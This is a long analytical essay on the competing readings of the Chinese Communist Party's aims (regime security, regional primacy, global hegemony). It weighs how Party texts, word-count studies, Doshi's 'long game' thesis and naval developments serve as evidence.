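# Regime Security or Global Hegemony: What the Chinese Communist Party Wants

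## The rival accounts of the Party's aims and how evidence can tell them apart

The Chinese Communist Party (the Party) has ruled the People's Republic of China since 1949. Governments and scholars abroad disagree about what its top leaders, often called "Beijing", want from the rest of the world. Some think these leaders mainly want to stay in power at home, others think they want to be the strongest force in East Asia, and others think they want to replace the United States as the world's leading state. The answer affects how other countries should arm, trade and negotiate, and what they should expect if China gains a lead in advanced artificial intelligence.

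### Who rules China

The Party had nearly 101.29 million members and more than 5.43 million local organisations at the end of 2025, according to Xinhua's *CPC membership grows to over 101 million* (2026). (CPC is the Party's own English abbreviation for Communist Party of China.) Very few members have any say in foreign policy. Roughly 300 officials sit on the Central Committee and 22 on the Politburo above it, according to The Standard's *China's Communist Party seeks to tighten discipline* (2026). The seven-member Politburo Standing Committee is at the top. Xi Jinping has led the Party as general secretary since 2012, and observers widely expect him to take a fourth five-year term in 2027, as ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026) reported.

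China's state institutions do not act as a check on the Party. The constitution does not separate powers, and the Party directs the ministries, the legislature, the courts, state-owned firms and the army, as the Turkish news site Haberler explained in *Çin Komünist Partisinin üye sayısı 101 milyonu aştı* (2026).

The People's Liberation Army (PLA) is the Party's army and takes its orders from the Party's Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs. A parallel state commission also exists, as MGR Online noted in August 2026. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the PLA's top general, Zhang Youxia. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, called this the most dramatic move yet in several years of purges in *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* (2026). By late October the Party commission had only two members,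 Xi and one general, instead of seven.

What the Party wants is almost the same as what Xi and a handful of colleagues want, and outsiders cannot hear their private discussions. Their public texts often leave the question open. One sentence in the CPC Central Committee's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026) gives members two reasons for stricter discipline: to consolidate the Party's long-term hold on government, and to achieve national rejuvenation, the official goal of a strong, modern and unified China by 2049. The sentence does not rank the two or present either as a means to the other.

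### Three readings

Regime security is the Party's continued monopoly on power inside China, safe from popular revolt, splits in the elite and foreign subversion. Scobell and He (2026), in *Why Getting China Half Right Risks Getting It All Wrong*, argue that it comes first and that Beijing's ambitions abroad tend to extend its priorities at home. In their account, China's leaders feel secure for the near future but worry about the longer run, because they believe the United States wants to end Party rule and break up the country. Kang, Wong and Chan (2025), in *What Does China Want?*, reach a similar view after studying Party articles and Xi's speeches.

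Regional primacy would make China the strongest power in East Asia, able to get its way there and limit the US military role. Walt (2025), in *Hedging on Hegemony*, uses the stronger term "regional hegemony" and thinks China would like it. He also thinks a Chinese bid would probably fail and would be unwise, so on this view China may never try for it.

Global hegemony means that one state sets and enforces the main rules of world politics and no rival can stop it. In *The long game*, Doshi (2021) argues that Beijing has worked since the end of the Cold War to displace the United States, first in Asia and now worldwide. By Doshi's definition, a hegemon can control other states by forcing them to comply, rewarding them for complying, or commanding them with an authority they accept as rightful. A state could be very rich and have a very large navy without being a hegemon.

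The three readings can all be true at once, because one aim can serve another. Leaders who cared only about staying in power might conclude that they will be safe only once US forces have left East Asia, and so pursue primacy as a means. They might go further and decide that one-party rule is never quite safe in a world whose rules favour democracies. Proving that survival is the final aim therefore does not prove that the aims abroad are small. The distinction between ends and means still matters for bargaining. Leaders who want primacy only because it makes them safe might accept another route to safety, such as credible assurances, but assurances will do very little to sway leaders who want primacy for its own sake.

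Chan (2026), in *The Defensive Aggressor*, makes the same distinction between goals and tactics. Chan lists regime stability, economic prosperity and territorial integrity as goals that have hardly changed since 1949, and treats the push for home-grown technology and for trade routes that bypass US-aligned chokepoints as new tactics for achieving them.

Some positions fall in between. Carnegie Endowment (2019) described a view of China as revisionist but not revolutionary, in which it wants more influence and some rules adjusted in its favour but does not want to bring down the whole system. Doshi's own sketch of a Chinese-led order begins with something looser than global hegemony as defined here. China would dominate Asia and hold "partial hegemony" over parts of the developing world, on less liberal terms than the American order, and this order might later spread to the industrialised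 countries. One could accept the first part of that sketch but doubt that the order would spread that far.

It is also possible that Beijing has no settled design. Doshi recalls the British diplomat Eyre Crowe, who in 1907 set out two hypotheses about a rising Germany. Either Berlin did not really know what it wanted, or it was consciously aiming at hegemony, first in Europe and eventually in the world. Crowe favored a cautious version of the second. More than a century later, assessments still differ on whether he was right.

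### What a state can do and what it means to do

Military capabilities are easier to measure than intentions, so analysts tend to infer intentions from them. But a country may buy weapons to use them, to deter others, or to prepare for a war it badly wants to avoid. In *We want to know what China wants* (Pearls and Irritations, 2026), Minran Liu, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Queensland, complains that people in this debate ask about intentions but answer with evidence about capabilities and distrust of authoritarian government. Scobell and He make the same complaint about Washington, and add that Chinese leaders likewise infer hostile American intent from American power.

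Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official under Donald Trump, wrote that if China subjugated Taiwan, "it could then lift its gaze to targets farther afield". The newsletter Pekingnology reprinted the passage in *What Does China Want?* (2025), a commentary on the article by Kang and colleagues. Colby's sentence describes an opportunity, and inferring an intention from it requires assuming that states take the opportunities they get.

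Offensive realists, of whom John Mearsheimer is the best known, argue that states seek all the power they can get because no world government protects them from one another and none can be sure what the others will want in the future. The type of government hardly matters on this theory, so a democratic China would also try to dominate its region. If the theory is right, Liu's objection loses much of its force, because a state's aims grow with its means and a count of its ships is evidence about its intentions. But the theory gives only limited support to the claim that the Party seeks global hegemony. Mearsheimer thinks the oceans put true world hegemony out of practical reach, so a great power tries to dominate its own region and stop rivals from dominating theirs.

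Defensive realists, following Kenneth Waltz, hold that states seek enough power to be safe, and that seeking more is usually self-defeating because their neighbours band together against them. Walt's advice that Washington should help its Asian partners balance against China fits this logic.

Defensive motives do not guarantee peace, because steps that one side takes for its own safety look like threats to the other, which responds in kind. Scholars call this the security dilemma. Chan gives several cases. Washington restricts exports of advanced chips, Beijing invests heavily in making its own, and Washington sees a bid to dominate the industry. After US pressure removed the Hong Kong-based firm CK Hutchison from key ports at the Panama Canal, Beijing summoned executives of Maersk and MSC, the shipping companies that had temporarily taken over. Chinese leaders could call that protecting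 a trade route and nearly everyone else could call it coercion, so an observer cannot infer the motive from the summons alone.

Scholars in this debate also label China a status quo power, meaning one broadly content with existing borders and rules, or a revisionist power, meaning one that seeks to change them. Readers learn little from either label unless the analyst specifies what counts as the status quo. Kang and colleagues call China a status quo power, and they count Taiwan among the places that the rest of the region has agreed are Chinese. Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues' *The Challenge of Studying What China Wants* (2026), a set of replies to Kang and colleagues' article, includes a letter objecting that armed conflict in the Taiwan Strait would shatter the regional status quo. Kang and colleagues are judging the status quo by diplomatic recognition, while the objection is based on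 who governs the island and on the peace that now holds there. Scobell and He report that Beijing accuses Washington of changing the status quo by drawing closer to Taipei.

According to the same letter, Beijing's tolerance for risk has risen as its capabilities have grown, even if its goals have stayed fixed. This matters for all the readings, because bolder conduct can come from greater capabilities without a change in aims. A run of clashes with neighbours is therefore not in itself proof that the aims have widened.

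### Evidence that separates the readings

Evidence is diagnostic when it is clearly more likely under one reading than under another. That it fits a reading is not enough, since it may fit the rival just as well. The odds form of Bayes' rule, the theorem in probability that governs how new evidence should change a belief, makes this exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds an analyst gives one reading over another before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds the analyst should give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first reading is true, divided by its probability if the second is true.

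This example compares global hegemony with regime security, leaving out regional primacy for simplicity, and uses invented numbers to show the arithmetic. An analyst starts with odds of 1 to 3 for hegemony, a probability of 25%. Xi then declares that China will never seek hegemony. There is a 95% chance that leaders who wanted only to stay in power would say this, and the same chance that leaders planning for hegemony would, since announcing the plan would unite everyone against it. The likelihood ratio is 95/95, or 1, so the odds stay at 1 to 3. Next the analyst observes conduct such as building a chain of distant bases larger than the protection of trade requires, and judges it 60% likely under hegemony and 20% likely under regime security. The likelihood ratio is 3, so the odds rise to 1 to 1, a probability of 50%.

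A reader commenting on the Pekingnology piece thought China's denial of hegemonic aims was worthless as evidence, because official discourse would look very similar whether or not China had such aims. The reader pointed out that imperial Japan spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere" against Western imperialism. Pekingnology argues that the denial does count, because Beijing teaches its peaceful self-image in schools and in Party training. That makes the image harder to contradict later, so leaders who expected to contradict it would hesitate to teach it. Gruffydd-Jones (2026), in *The Challenges of Asking "What China Wants"*, replies that what leaders want their people to believe is not the same as what the leaders themselves believe.

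In the invented numbers, this dispute is about whether a speech is 95% likely to include the denial under both accounts or, say, 95% likely under hegemony and 99% likely under regime security. In the second case the ratio would be about 0.96, so one speech would barely move the odds. A hundred independent speeches would cut the odds of hegemony about sixtyfold, but these speeches repeat one approved line, so a hundred of them are closer to a single piece of evidence. A speech that conspicuously left the denial out would be far more informative. It would be 5% likely under hegemony and 1% likely under regime security, so it would multiply the odds of hegemony by five.

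The 60% and 20% are also open to argument. Someone who thinks that frightened leaders overbuild might put the chance of the bases being built at 50% if the regime-security account is right. The ratio would then fall to 1.2 and the final odds would be 2 to 5. In much of the disagreement over China, both sides agree about what happened but differ over how likely it would have been if the other side were right.

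When the Trump administration imposed tariffs of 125% in April 2025, Scobell and He write, it expected economic pain to make Beijing give in. Beijing instead responded with its own tariffs and restrictions on rare earths, which they attribute to the leaders' fear of looking weak before their own public. This explanation is plausible, and the episode is evidence against the view that material pressure alone would decide the dispute. But it does little to separate the three readings, because leaders seeking primacy or hegemony would also have refused to yield.

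Liu challenges analysts to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Chinese military expansion, anger at American deployments and even fear of containment can all be read as proof of ambition, and an analyst who can name no contrary evidence has, in Liu's words, "already decided". Liu aims this mainly at those who see a drive for dominance, without claiming that Kang and colleagues are right. The challenge applies equally to the regime-security reading. If every base, loan and warship is explained as protecting Party rule, no conduct could count against that reading. It becomes testable only when its proponents say where Beijing's aims stop. Commitments like the following would meet Liu's challenge.

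| Reading | Conduct to expect as China's power grows | Evidence that should lower confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Regime security | Effort goes first to control at home and to foreign threats against it; territorial claims stay fixed | New claims, or costly attempts to command distant states that pose no threat to Party rule |
| Regional primacy | Steady pressure on US forces and alliances in East Asia; demands for deference from neighbours | Long tolerance of US alliances that Beijing could cheaply weaken |
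| Global hegemony | Forces, partners and institutions able to enforce rules worldwide; willingness to pay for leadership beyond Asia | Repeated refusal of those costs when an opening arises |

Restraint is evidence of Beijing's aims only where it had the means to act. In 1990 China could not have run a chain of distant bases whatever its leaders wanted, so the absence of such bases then is not evidence of their aims. Intentions can also change. Liu doubts that China's leaders have a grand plan for 2049 and suspects that they may not yet know what they will want. Scobell and He, who think present aims are mostly domestic, allow that taking Taiwan could lead Beijing to look further out into the Pacific.

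## Which Chinese texts reveal intentions, and what counting them shows

The Party and the Chinese state publish so much that one can find a sentence to support almost any view of their aims. Analysts therefore ask who approved a text and who its intended readers were before interpreting it.

### Who speaks for the leadership

Michael Swaine, an American analyst of Chinese security policy, classifies texts as authoritative, semi-authoritative or non-authoritative in *Chinese Views of U.S. Decline*, published in China Leadership Monitor. The leadership commits itself to the wording of authoritative texts. Semi-authoritative texts come from official outlets or writers close to power but lack that commitment, and non-authoritative texts contain their authors' opinions. Swaine warns that even a careful reading of public sources cannot show how beliefs held in Beijing, such as the belief that America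 is declining, influence policy.

The report that the general secretary delivers to each Party congress, every five years, ranks highest. Officials spend months on the draft, and senior Party members comment on it before anyone outside sees it. The usual order from there is roughly this:

| Text | Who stands behind it | Caution for the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Party congress reports and Central Committee decisions | The leadership as a whole | Wording is often vague because many people had to agree to it |
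| Speeches by Xi and other top leaders | The speaker and, in Xi's case, the Party | Officials may publish a speech months later, or only in part |
| *People's Daily* editorials | The Central Committee, which owns the newspaper | Most articles in the paper are not editorials |
| *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal | The Central Committee | An article's weight depends on who signed it |
| Government white papers | The State Council, China's cabinet | Officials write them largely for foreigners |
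| Military textbooks | PLA academies | They cover how to fight a war, and leaders decide whether to start one |
| Scholars' articles | The author, within the censors' limits | A bold article may be an attempt to change policy |
| Tabloids such as the *Global Times* | The editors | Outrage sells |

The order is only rough. *Qiushi* prints speeches by Xi, which outrank any newspaper editorial, next to essays by minor officials. The *People's Daily* also runs commentaries under collective pen names that outsiders can mistake for real people's names. "Guo Jiping", for instance, is short for "important commentary on international affairs", according to China Media Project's *China in 2020* (2020).

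State ownership does not make a text authoritative, since the state owns most Chinese news organisations. Pekingnology's *When "State Influence" Becomes a Shortcut* describes a dispute over a story about Tesla on the American website Electrek. Zichen Wang, who runs the newsletter, traced the story to a local state-owned newsroom that had once spoken up for a detained journalist and was not a typical mouthpiece. His critic replied that Wang overstated the error and that Electrek was broadly right about Chinese pressure on Tesla. Both may have a point, because a report can be true without being a message from the leadership.

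Retired officers' statements are easier to misread. In December 2018 Luo Yuan, a retired major general and regular media commentator, suggested in a speech in Shenzhen that sinking two American aircraft carriers would break Washington's will to fight. Some foreign outlets called him a rear admiral, because the Chinese word for his rank, *shaojiang*, can mean either. Their readers could easily have mistaken a commentator's bravado for naval planning.

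### Texts for home, texts for abroad

A toast to a visiting president and a speech to the Central Committee have equal rank if Xi gives both, but he chooses his words for different reasons in each. In January 2026 he met the leaders of South Korea, Canada and Ireland and spoke to each about multilateralism and mutual benefit. The Jamestown Foundation's *Party Messaging Belies International Outreach* compared these remarks with almost 40 articles that the *People's Daily* ran that month on countries including the United States and its treaty allies, and found that the two often contrasted starkly.

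Translation can create a similar gap within one speech. At the Party's centenary in July 2021, Xi said in Chinese that foreigners who tried to bully China would bash their heads bloody against a great wall of steel. The official English version said they would be "on a collision course" with it, which loses the menace. But readers of a literal translation may not know that the phrase about bloody heads is a stock idiom for failing badly.

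Party writers also use set formulas, known as *tifa*, which they do not change casually. In 2017 Xi told the Party congress that China was still in an important period of strategic opportunity. In 2022 he said instead that opportunities, risks and challenges existed side by side. Officials could infer from the change that the leadership expected a harsher world. Some analysts read the official press every day to look for such changes. *Manoj Kewalramani on Reading the People's Daily, Daily* (Peaple, 2022) is an interview with one of them, who has published a daily summary of the People's Daily since 2020.

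Some formulas are warnings. The *People's Daily* printed an old phrase meaning roughly "don't say we didn't warn you" before China's border wars with India in 1962 and Vietnam in 1979. It printed the phrase again in 2019, during a dispute with Washington over rare earths, and no war followed. Beijing uses the formula to show that it wants others to take a matter seriously, but the formula is a poor guide to what Beijing will do next.

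### What Kang, Wong and Chan counted

Analysts who read closely can still pick the quotations that suit them. In a summer 2025 article in *International Security*, Kang, Wong and Chan tried to avoid this by counting. They used about 12,000 articles and hundreds of speeches by Xi. Their main evidence came from the *People's Daily*, *Qiushi* and speeches by senior officials, so it included little from the tabloid editors and retired generals who supply many of the most alarming quotations. With computer-assisted text analysis, they traced the expressions "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States".

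The study finds that "struggle" (*douzheng*) refers mainly to domestic problems, though it can sound like a call to fight foreigners. Other work supports this. China Media Project's *The Party Is Struggling* (2019) counted *People's Daily* articles containing "great struggle" from 1976 onwards. At the end of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign of political upheaval, the targets were most often people inside the Party or Chinese society, though they also included American "imperialism". Brookings' *Douzheng* reads Xi's use of the word partly as an appeal to Chinese people not to become complacent or lose hope. It also points out that Xi tells the Party to "be good at struggling" as well as to dare to struggle, which suggests that the leadership weighs risks and can be deterred.

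*What China Doesn't Want* (Kang, Wong and Chan, 2025), a shorter version of the argument for the magazine *Foreign Affairs*, reports that "Rise of the East, decline of the West" had appeared in only 32 *People's Daily* articles. It gives no count for the other two expressions. The authors think the phrase describes a trend and that leaders use it mostly to argue for a stronger state at home. They write that Xi used it in an internal speech in 2023 to praise his domestic programme, which he presented as a model of faster growth for developing countries but said others could not import.

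The small number shows that the phrase is not an everyday slogan, but it shows less about how much the phrase matters to policymakers. China Leadership Monitor describes what is probably the same speech, which Xi gave to new members of the Central Committee and in which he contrasted the rise of the East with Western countries "increasingly mired in difficulties". A few hundred of the most powerful people in China heard it, but a newspaper count gives the speech no extra weight. The Party theorist Xin, in *Chinese Modernization and the "Rise of the East"*, writes that judging the trend correctly will profoundly influence how China forms its international strategy, so at least one official scholar does not treat it as a domestic matter. Yet belief in American decline need not make Beijing bolder. Until recently, according to the same China Leadership Monitor article, Chinese officials mostly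 concluded that time was on their side and that they should avoid provoking a country that could still lash out.

The third expression is a denial that China wants to displace the United States. Kang and colleagues write that when Xi speaks of the rising East, he often adds that "China has no intention to change the United States, nor to replace it." Xi gave Joe Biden a similar assurance in Bali in November 2022, but any leader would tell an American president this, whatever their intentions.

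The authors also ran two broader searches of speeches. In the 176 speeches from 2012 to 2024 in which Xi referred to the United States, the dominant theme was cooperation, and he paired the country's name most often with words such as "engagement" and "development". They then closely read 290 speeches that Xi and two of his foreign ministers, Yang Jiechi and Wang Yi, gave between 2012 and 2025. They found no mention of a wish to be a hegemon that sets global rules unilaterally. This is a strict test, since a leader could hope for something close to that without ever describing it in those terms.

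Kang and colleagues conclude that China's aims are "unambiguous, enduring, and limited". The word counts bear mostly on "unambiguous". For "enduring", they trace most of Beijing's concerns back to the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912, an argument that does not depend on the counts. For "limited", they argue that China's territorial claims have not grown as the country has grown.

Beijing liked the conclusion, and the state broadcaster CGTN reported it to foreign audiences that September in *U.S. study challenges Washington's view of China's rise* (2025). Beijing's approval is not evidence against the conclusion, since a government will repeat a flattering claim whether or not it is true.

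Counts of other material give a less friendly picture. Wilson Center's *Understanding the Chinese Government's Growing Use of Anti-American Propaganda* analysed 1,776 *People's Daily* editorials about America from 2004 to 2023. It found that the newspaper has pushed three hostile narratives harder since about 2018, including one that America is a dangerous hegemon out to harm China and other countries. Lim and Dukalskis examined over 45,000 articles from 2003 to 2022 by Xinhua, the state news agency, that contain "so-called" or its Chinese equivalent, which propagandists put before ideas they want to discredit. Xinhua used the phrase against perceived challenges to China's sovereignty throughout the period, and political rivalry with the United States became a more important theme. None of this contradicts Kang and colleagues directly, because a government can loathe a rival without wanting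 to take its place. But "cooperation" describes how Xi talks when he names the United States, not everything the Party tells its own people.

### The letters of summer 2026

A year later, *International Security* printed four letters about the article, with a reply by Kang, Wong and Chan. Doshi, Gruffydd-Jones and Arash Heydarian Pashakhanlou of the Swedish Defence University each wrote one, and Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall wrote the fourth together.

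Doshi, whose own reading of Party texts finds a long-term plan to displace the United States, criticises Kang and colleagues' method. According to a summary in Pearls and Irritations, he argues that they cherry-pick, and so can too easily take silence about an ambition as proof that it does not exist. Even a study that counts phrases can cherry-pick, because researchers choose which ones to count. "Struggle" and "rise of the East" are phrases quoted by Americans who worry about China. A study built around "national rejuvenation" or "community of common destiny", Xi's phrase for the world order he advocates, might have produced a different picture from the same newspapers.

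The absence of larger ambitions from Chinese texts is informative only if leaders who had them would probably have mentioned them. Kang and colleagues think such leaders would have done so at the party's centenary in 2021, their best opportunity, and report that Xi mentioned foreign policy only to oppose aggression abroad. But in that speech Xi also said that China must keep working to build "a human community with a shared future", the newer official translation of "community of common destiny". This is a statement about foreign policy, although whether it expresses an ambition for global leadership is disputed. A search for "hegemony" or "leadership" would miss it.

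In the exchange by Doshi and colleagues, Ghiselli and Hall raise the most direct objection to the counts. They argue that attention to frequency "can miss crucial pieces of evidence", and that a search for "the United States" misses the euphemisms Beijing usually uses to attack it. Leaving these out can make a leader look much friendlier than he is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a leader gives 100 speeches touching on the United States. He is friendly in 60, all of which name the country, and hostile in the other 40, of which only 10 name it and 30 complain of "certain countries". A search by name finds 70 speeches, of which 60, or 86%, are friendly, whereas the true share is 60%.

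Xi does talk this way. His New Year addresses generally leave other countries unnamed, but Jamestown Foundation found an allusion to American actions in a speech he gave to a political advisory body on 31 December 2025, the same day as his New Year address. In March 2023 he accused Western countries "led by the United States" of containing, encircling and suppressing China. Analysts noticed because he rarely says this outright, but in a word count it is one speech among many. Close reading of whole speeches suffers less from this problem than a search by name, so the objection weakens the finding from the 176 speeches more than the finding from the 290.

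Rare passages also matter because a word count treats a Party congress report like any other text unless the analyst gives it more weight. The Asan Forum's *The Persistent, Soaring Ambitions of Xi Jinping's "New Era"* bases its case for very large ambitions on a handful of passages in the 2017 and 2022 congress reports. In one, Xi speaks of China having reached "a leading position" in economic and technological strength and in defence. The congress reports are a sound choice of document, though readers may think the paper stretches their words too far.

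Totals also change for reasons unrelated to intentions. Mercatus Center found that the *People's Daily* cut its foreign coverage after 2013 from more than 14,000 articles a year to roughly half that. A phrase that appeared in 1% of foreign stories would have fallen from 140 appearances a year to about 70, even if editors kept using it at the same rate. Lingua Sinica, which tracks Chinese media, reported that headline counts also rise and fall with the political calendar. It found that Xi's headline mentions dropped by 21% in 2025, which few people would interpret as an equal loss of power.

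Gruffydd-Jones objects that the data show only what China says it wants. In a passage Gruffydd-Jones quotes from the article, the authors concede that "it is impossible to know whether the stated goals are empty rhetoric". They argue that the words are at least what Beijing wants its own people to believe, and much of the value of their counts depends on how much that reveals about Beijing's intentions.

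### Whether lessons taught at home bind the leaders

The Party puts effort into the teaching. In September 2021 it added "Xi Jinping Thought" to the curriculum from primary school to graduate programmes, for children as young as seven, and told primary teachers to "plant the seeds of loving the party" (Teng and Chen 2021). Pekingnology's argument that such lessons act as a constraint assumes that citizens come to expect peaceful conduct and would lose trust in leaders who disappointed them.

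Both assumptions are weak. A promise binds a government only if somebody would be angry to see it broken, and a public brought up on patriotism may enjoy its country's expansion. Leaders can also rename what they do. China's defence white papers from around 2000 presented its lack of military bases abroad as a matter of principle. In 2017 it opened one in Djibouti and called it a support facility, with no visible backlash at home. Patriotic schooling probably constrains leaders far more on Taiwan, because they have taught every child that the island is Chinese and would find it dangerous to let it go.

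Denny Roy of the East-West Center in Honolulu, writing in Asia Times, adds that governments leave out of official discourse whatever sounds dishonourable. He writes that Chinese officials do not announce that they will bully other governments, carry out cyberattacks or hold foreigners as political hostages, yet these things happen. The Pekingnology reader who brought up Japan's "co-prosperity sphere" has the impression that Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union and Napoleonic France also mostly spoke of protecting trade or resisting someone else's domination before they took on hegemonic roles, and asks for better comparisons. A proper test would also need to include rising powers that made modest promises and kept them, since a list of only hegemons cannot show how often such promises are false.

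Roy's examples show that Beijing's silence about an ambition is poor evidence that it lacks one, but they do not show that Beijing wants hegemony. Someone who dismisses every peaceful statement as a lie while taking every threat at face value is also quoting selectively. Pekingnology proposes applying one standard to both. Beijing professes peace in general and threatens coercion over a short list of core interests. Analysts can examine its conduct as well as its statements to see whether that list has grown longer as China has grown stronger, or whether Beijing has only enforced it harder.

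Even if the denial is sincere, a Chinese leader can still expect China to lead, because the Party uses "hegemony" as a term of abuse for strong states bullying weak ones. Ryan Hass, who has read many of the same public statements, thinks Beijing is content to gather power patiently until other countries broadly recognise China as the leader of a new political order.

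## The argument that Beijing follows a phased plan to displace the United States

Doshi thinks the patience that Hass describes is part of a strategy. In *The Long Game*, which he finished before joining President Biden's National Security Council in 2021, he argues that Beijing has changed its methods for displacing the United States whenever its view of American strength has changed.

### Doshi's definition and test

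Doshi defines a grand strategy as a state's theory of how to reach its main objectives. The state must hold the theory deliberately and coordinate military, economic and political means to carry it out. He thinks such coordination is rare and that most great powers have no grand strategy. If admirals want more ships and trade officials want more exports, both may weaken the United States, but that alone would not be a grand strategy.

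To show that China meets this standard, Doshi looks for strategic concepts in authoritative texts, institutions capable of coordinating policy, and conduct that matches the concepts. His main evidence on institutions is the Party, whose centralised structure lets its leaders direct soldiers, diplomats and trade negotiators together. His texts include memoirs, biographies and daily records of senior officials, which he collected from libraries, bookshops in Taiwan and Hong Kong, and Chinese shopping sites. He concedes that no single document contains the whole strategy, so he pieces it together from Party formulas, giving most weight to the "line", then to "guidelines", then to ordinary policies.

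The test is demanding because it requires China's military, diplomatic and trade policies to change at the same time. If the navy had changed strategy in 1998, the diplomats in 2004 and the trade officials in 2012, the different timing would seriously weaken Doshi's argument, even if each change had hurt the United States.

According to *China's Grand Strategy*, Mastro's (2022) review of the book, Doshi thinks a rising power changes its strategy based on how threatening the leading power seems and how far it still lags behind that power. China accommodated the United States late in the Cold War, when the Soviet Union worried it more. A rising power that feels both threatened and weak will "blunt" the leading power's ability to control it. As the gap narrows, it begins "building" its own control over its neighbours, and eventually it tries to do both worldwide, which Doshi calls "expansion".

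### Three phases since 1989

| | Blunting, 1989–2008 | Building, 2008–2016 | Expansion, from 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Tiananmen protests, Gulf War, Soviet collapse | Global financial crisis | Brexit and Trump's election, then the pandemic |
| Guiding phrase | "Hide capabilities and bide time" | "Actively accomplish something" | "Great changes unseen in a century" |
| Military instrument | Submarines, mines and anti-ship missiles | Aircraft carriers and amphibious forces | A PLA able to operate worldwide |
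| Political instrument | Joining regional bodies and stalling them | Founding new regional bodies | Leadership of global institutions |
| Economic instrument | Secure access to the US market | Belt and Road projects that create leverage | Leadership in technologies such as AI; a weaker dollar |

The events of 1989 to 1991 frightened Beijing. The Tiananmen protests suggested that American ideas could bring down the Party, and the Soviet collapse removed the enemy that had made China useful to Washington. In the Gulf War the United States crushed an Iraqi army that Chinese analysts thought alarmingly similar to their own. Beijing then joined regional organisations it had previously shunned, partly for fear that Washington would turn one of them into an Asian NATO, and used their rules to slow their work. Congress was also threatening to revoke China's most-favoured-nation status, the normal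 tariff treatment that kept its exports competitive. Beijing worked to make that status permanent so that it could keep trading with the United States without facing the threat again.

President Hu Jintao announced the next phase to China's ambassadors in 2009. He cited "a major change in the balance of international forces" and said China now had to "actively accomplish something", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Review of Rush Doshi's "The Long Game"*. Beijing later launched the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank and promoted a little-known Asian security forum that excluded the United States.

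The third phrase adapts a line from 1872. Li Hongzhang, a Qing dynasty official who wanted China to build modern ships, warned of "great changes not seen in three thousand years", by which he meant Western power and technology. Xi has used his version since 2017. In a speech that Doshi quotes, Xi told officials to keep in mind both national rejuvenation and the great changes, and called this "the basic starting point of our planning work". Doshi interprets the changes mainly as an opportunity created by Western decline. He adds that Beijing saw a danger too, because it believed Washington was retreating from the world while becoming more alert to China.

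The dates in this last phase fit the argument less well. The pandemic began in 2020, so it cannot have triggered a strategy that started in 2017, though it may have made Beijing more confident in that strategy.

### From submarines to aircraft carriers

Doshi applies the argument to China's navy. After 1991, he writes, Chinese planners moved away from "sea control", the ability to use and hold distant waters, towards "sea denial", the ability to stop an enemy from using the waters near China. They vowed to build "whatever the enemy fears". China acquired the world's largest stock of mines, its largest submarine fleet and its first anti-ship ballistic missile. It put off aircraft carriers because they were expensive, easy for the Americans to sink and likely to alarm the neighbours.

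Mines can close a strait, but escorting a tanker or landing troops on an island requires ships. After 2008 Beijing invested in ships for these tasks, including carriers. Doshi argues that the financial crisis made the United States look weaker, so Beijing was more willing to accept the risks that had held it back.

The purchase of China's first carrier hull complicates Doshi's timing. The Maritime Executive dates the PLA's decision to build carriers to the late 1990s, when it recruited a tycoon to buy an unfinished Ukrainian carrier, supposedly for use as a floating casino. He also got the blueprints and engines. The deal suggests that Beijing wanted the option of building carriers well before the crisis, though it does not refute Doshi, because buying a hull is a much smaller commitment than building a fleet. Mastro adds that China had more destroyers but fewer submarines in 2010 than in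 2000.

China's growing wealth may also explain the timing of its naval expansion. Its economy more than quadrupled in dollar terms between 1998 and 2008, and a richer country can afford a larger navy regardless of its view of the American financial system. But cost cannot explain the whole delay in acquiring an aircraft carrier, since Thailand commissioned a small one in 1997.

A defensive China would also have had uses for such ships. The Carnegie Endowment lists protecting the sea route to the Persian Gulf, fighting piracy and evacuating Chinese citizens from danger, along with a vaguer wish to look like a major power. It concludes that these missions would probably require some carriers, as well as destroyers, supply ships and a few resupply bases near the Middle East.

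China's carriers fit a regional aim at least as well as a plan to displace the United States, because they are much more frightening to the Philippines than to the US Navy. Mastro notes that a Chinese carrier would do little to deter the United States, and that a scholar at China's National Defense University thought it more useful against "trouble-making countries".

The carriers are therefore some evidence that Beijing wants more than to keep attackers away from its coast, but only weak evidence that it seeks global hegemony rather than regional primacy. Supply ships and access to distant ports would be more informative, because a fleet needs them to fight far from home for long. Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours military restraint, judges that China still lacks the logistics to sustain intensive carrier operations beyond the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan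 through Taiwan to the Philippines.

### Older and rival versions of the thesis

In *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015), the longtime Pentagon adviser Michael Pillsbury made the bolder claim that China has had a secret plan since 1949 to replace the United States as the leading superpower by the People's Republic's centenary in 2049. Doshi calls this somewhat overstated and says it relies in key places on Pillsbury's personal authority and on anecdotes. He also cites *The Devil Is in the Footnotes*, a critique by the China analyst Jude Blanchette.

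A secret plan is hard to test. *A Thorough Explanation of China's Long-Term Strategy* (Mattis, 2021) quotes Deng Xiaoping telling the United Nations in 1974 that if China ever became a bullying superpower, the world should help the Chinese people overthrow it. Someone who believes in the marathon can dismiss the speech as deception. After 1949 China allied with the Soviet Union, fell out with it and then drew close to Washington, and a theory that fits all of these turns explains little. Doshi's version starts in 1989, draws on texts that others can check and dates each change, so critics can show where it goes wrong.

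In *A Contest for Supremacy*, one of the works Doshi builds on, the political scientist Aaron Friedberg argues that Beijing wants to replace the United States as the dominant power in Asia, preferably without a war, and that the Party's fear of American subversion makes the rivalry worse. In his account, Beijing's aim is regional primacy, and regime security is a large part of the motive.

In *Danger Zone* (2022), Hal Brands and Michael Beckley agree that Beijing has very large ambitions but think its power is close to its peak. They expect it to take more risks in the 2020s because its leaders fear that their chance is slipping away. Chinese aggression in this decade would fit both their theory and Doshi's, which expects Beijing to be bold when it thinks America is weak.

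### Whether the phases were planned

One objection is that Doshi sees a plan in policy that was improvised. In *Why There Might Be No Long Game for China* (Oxford Political Review, 2021), Junyang Hu accuses him of reasoning backwards from the result. China has risen and the United States has lost ground, but America's domestic divisions and the ordinary growth of a poor country could explain much of that without a Chinese plan.

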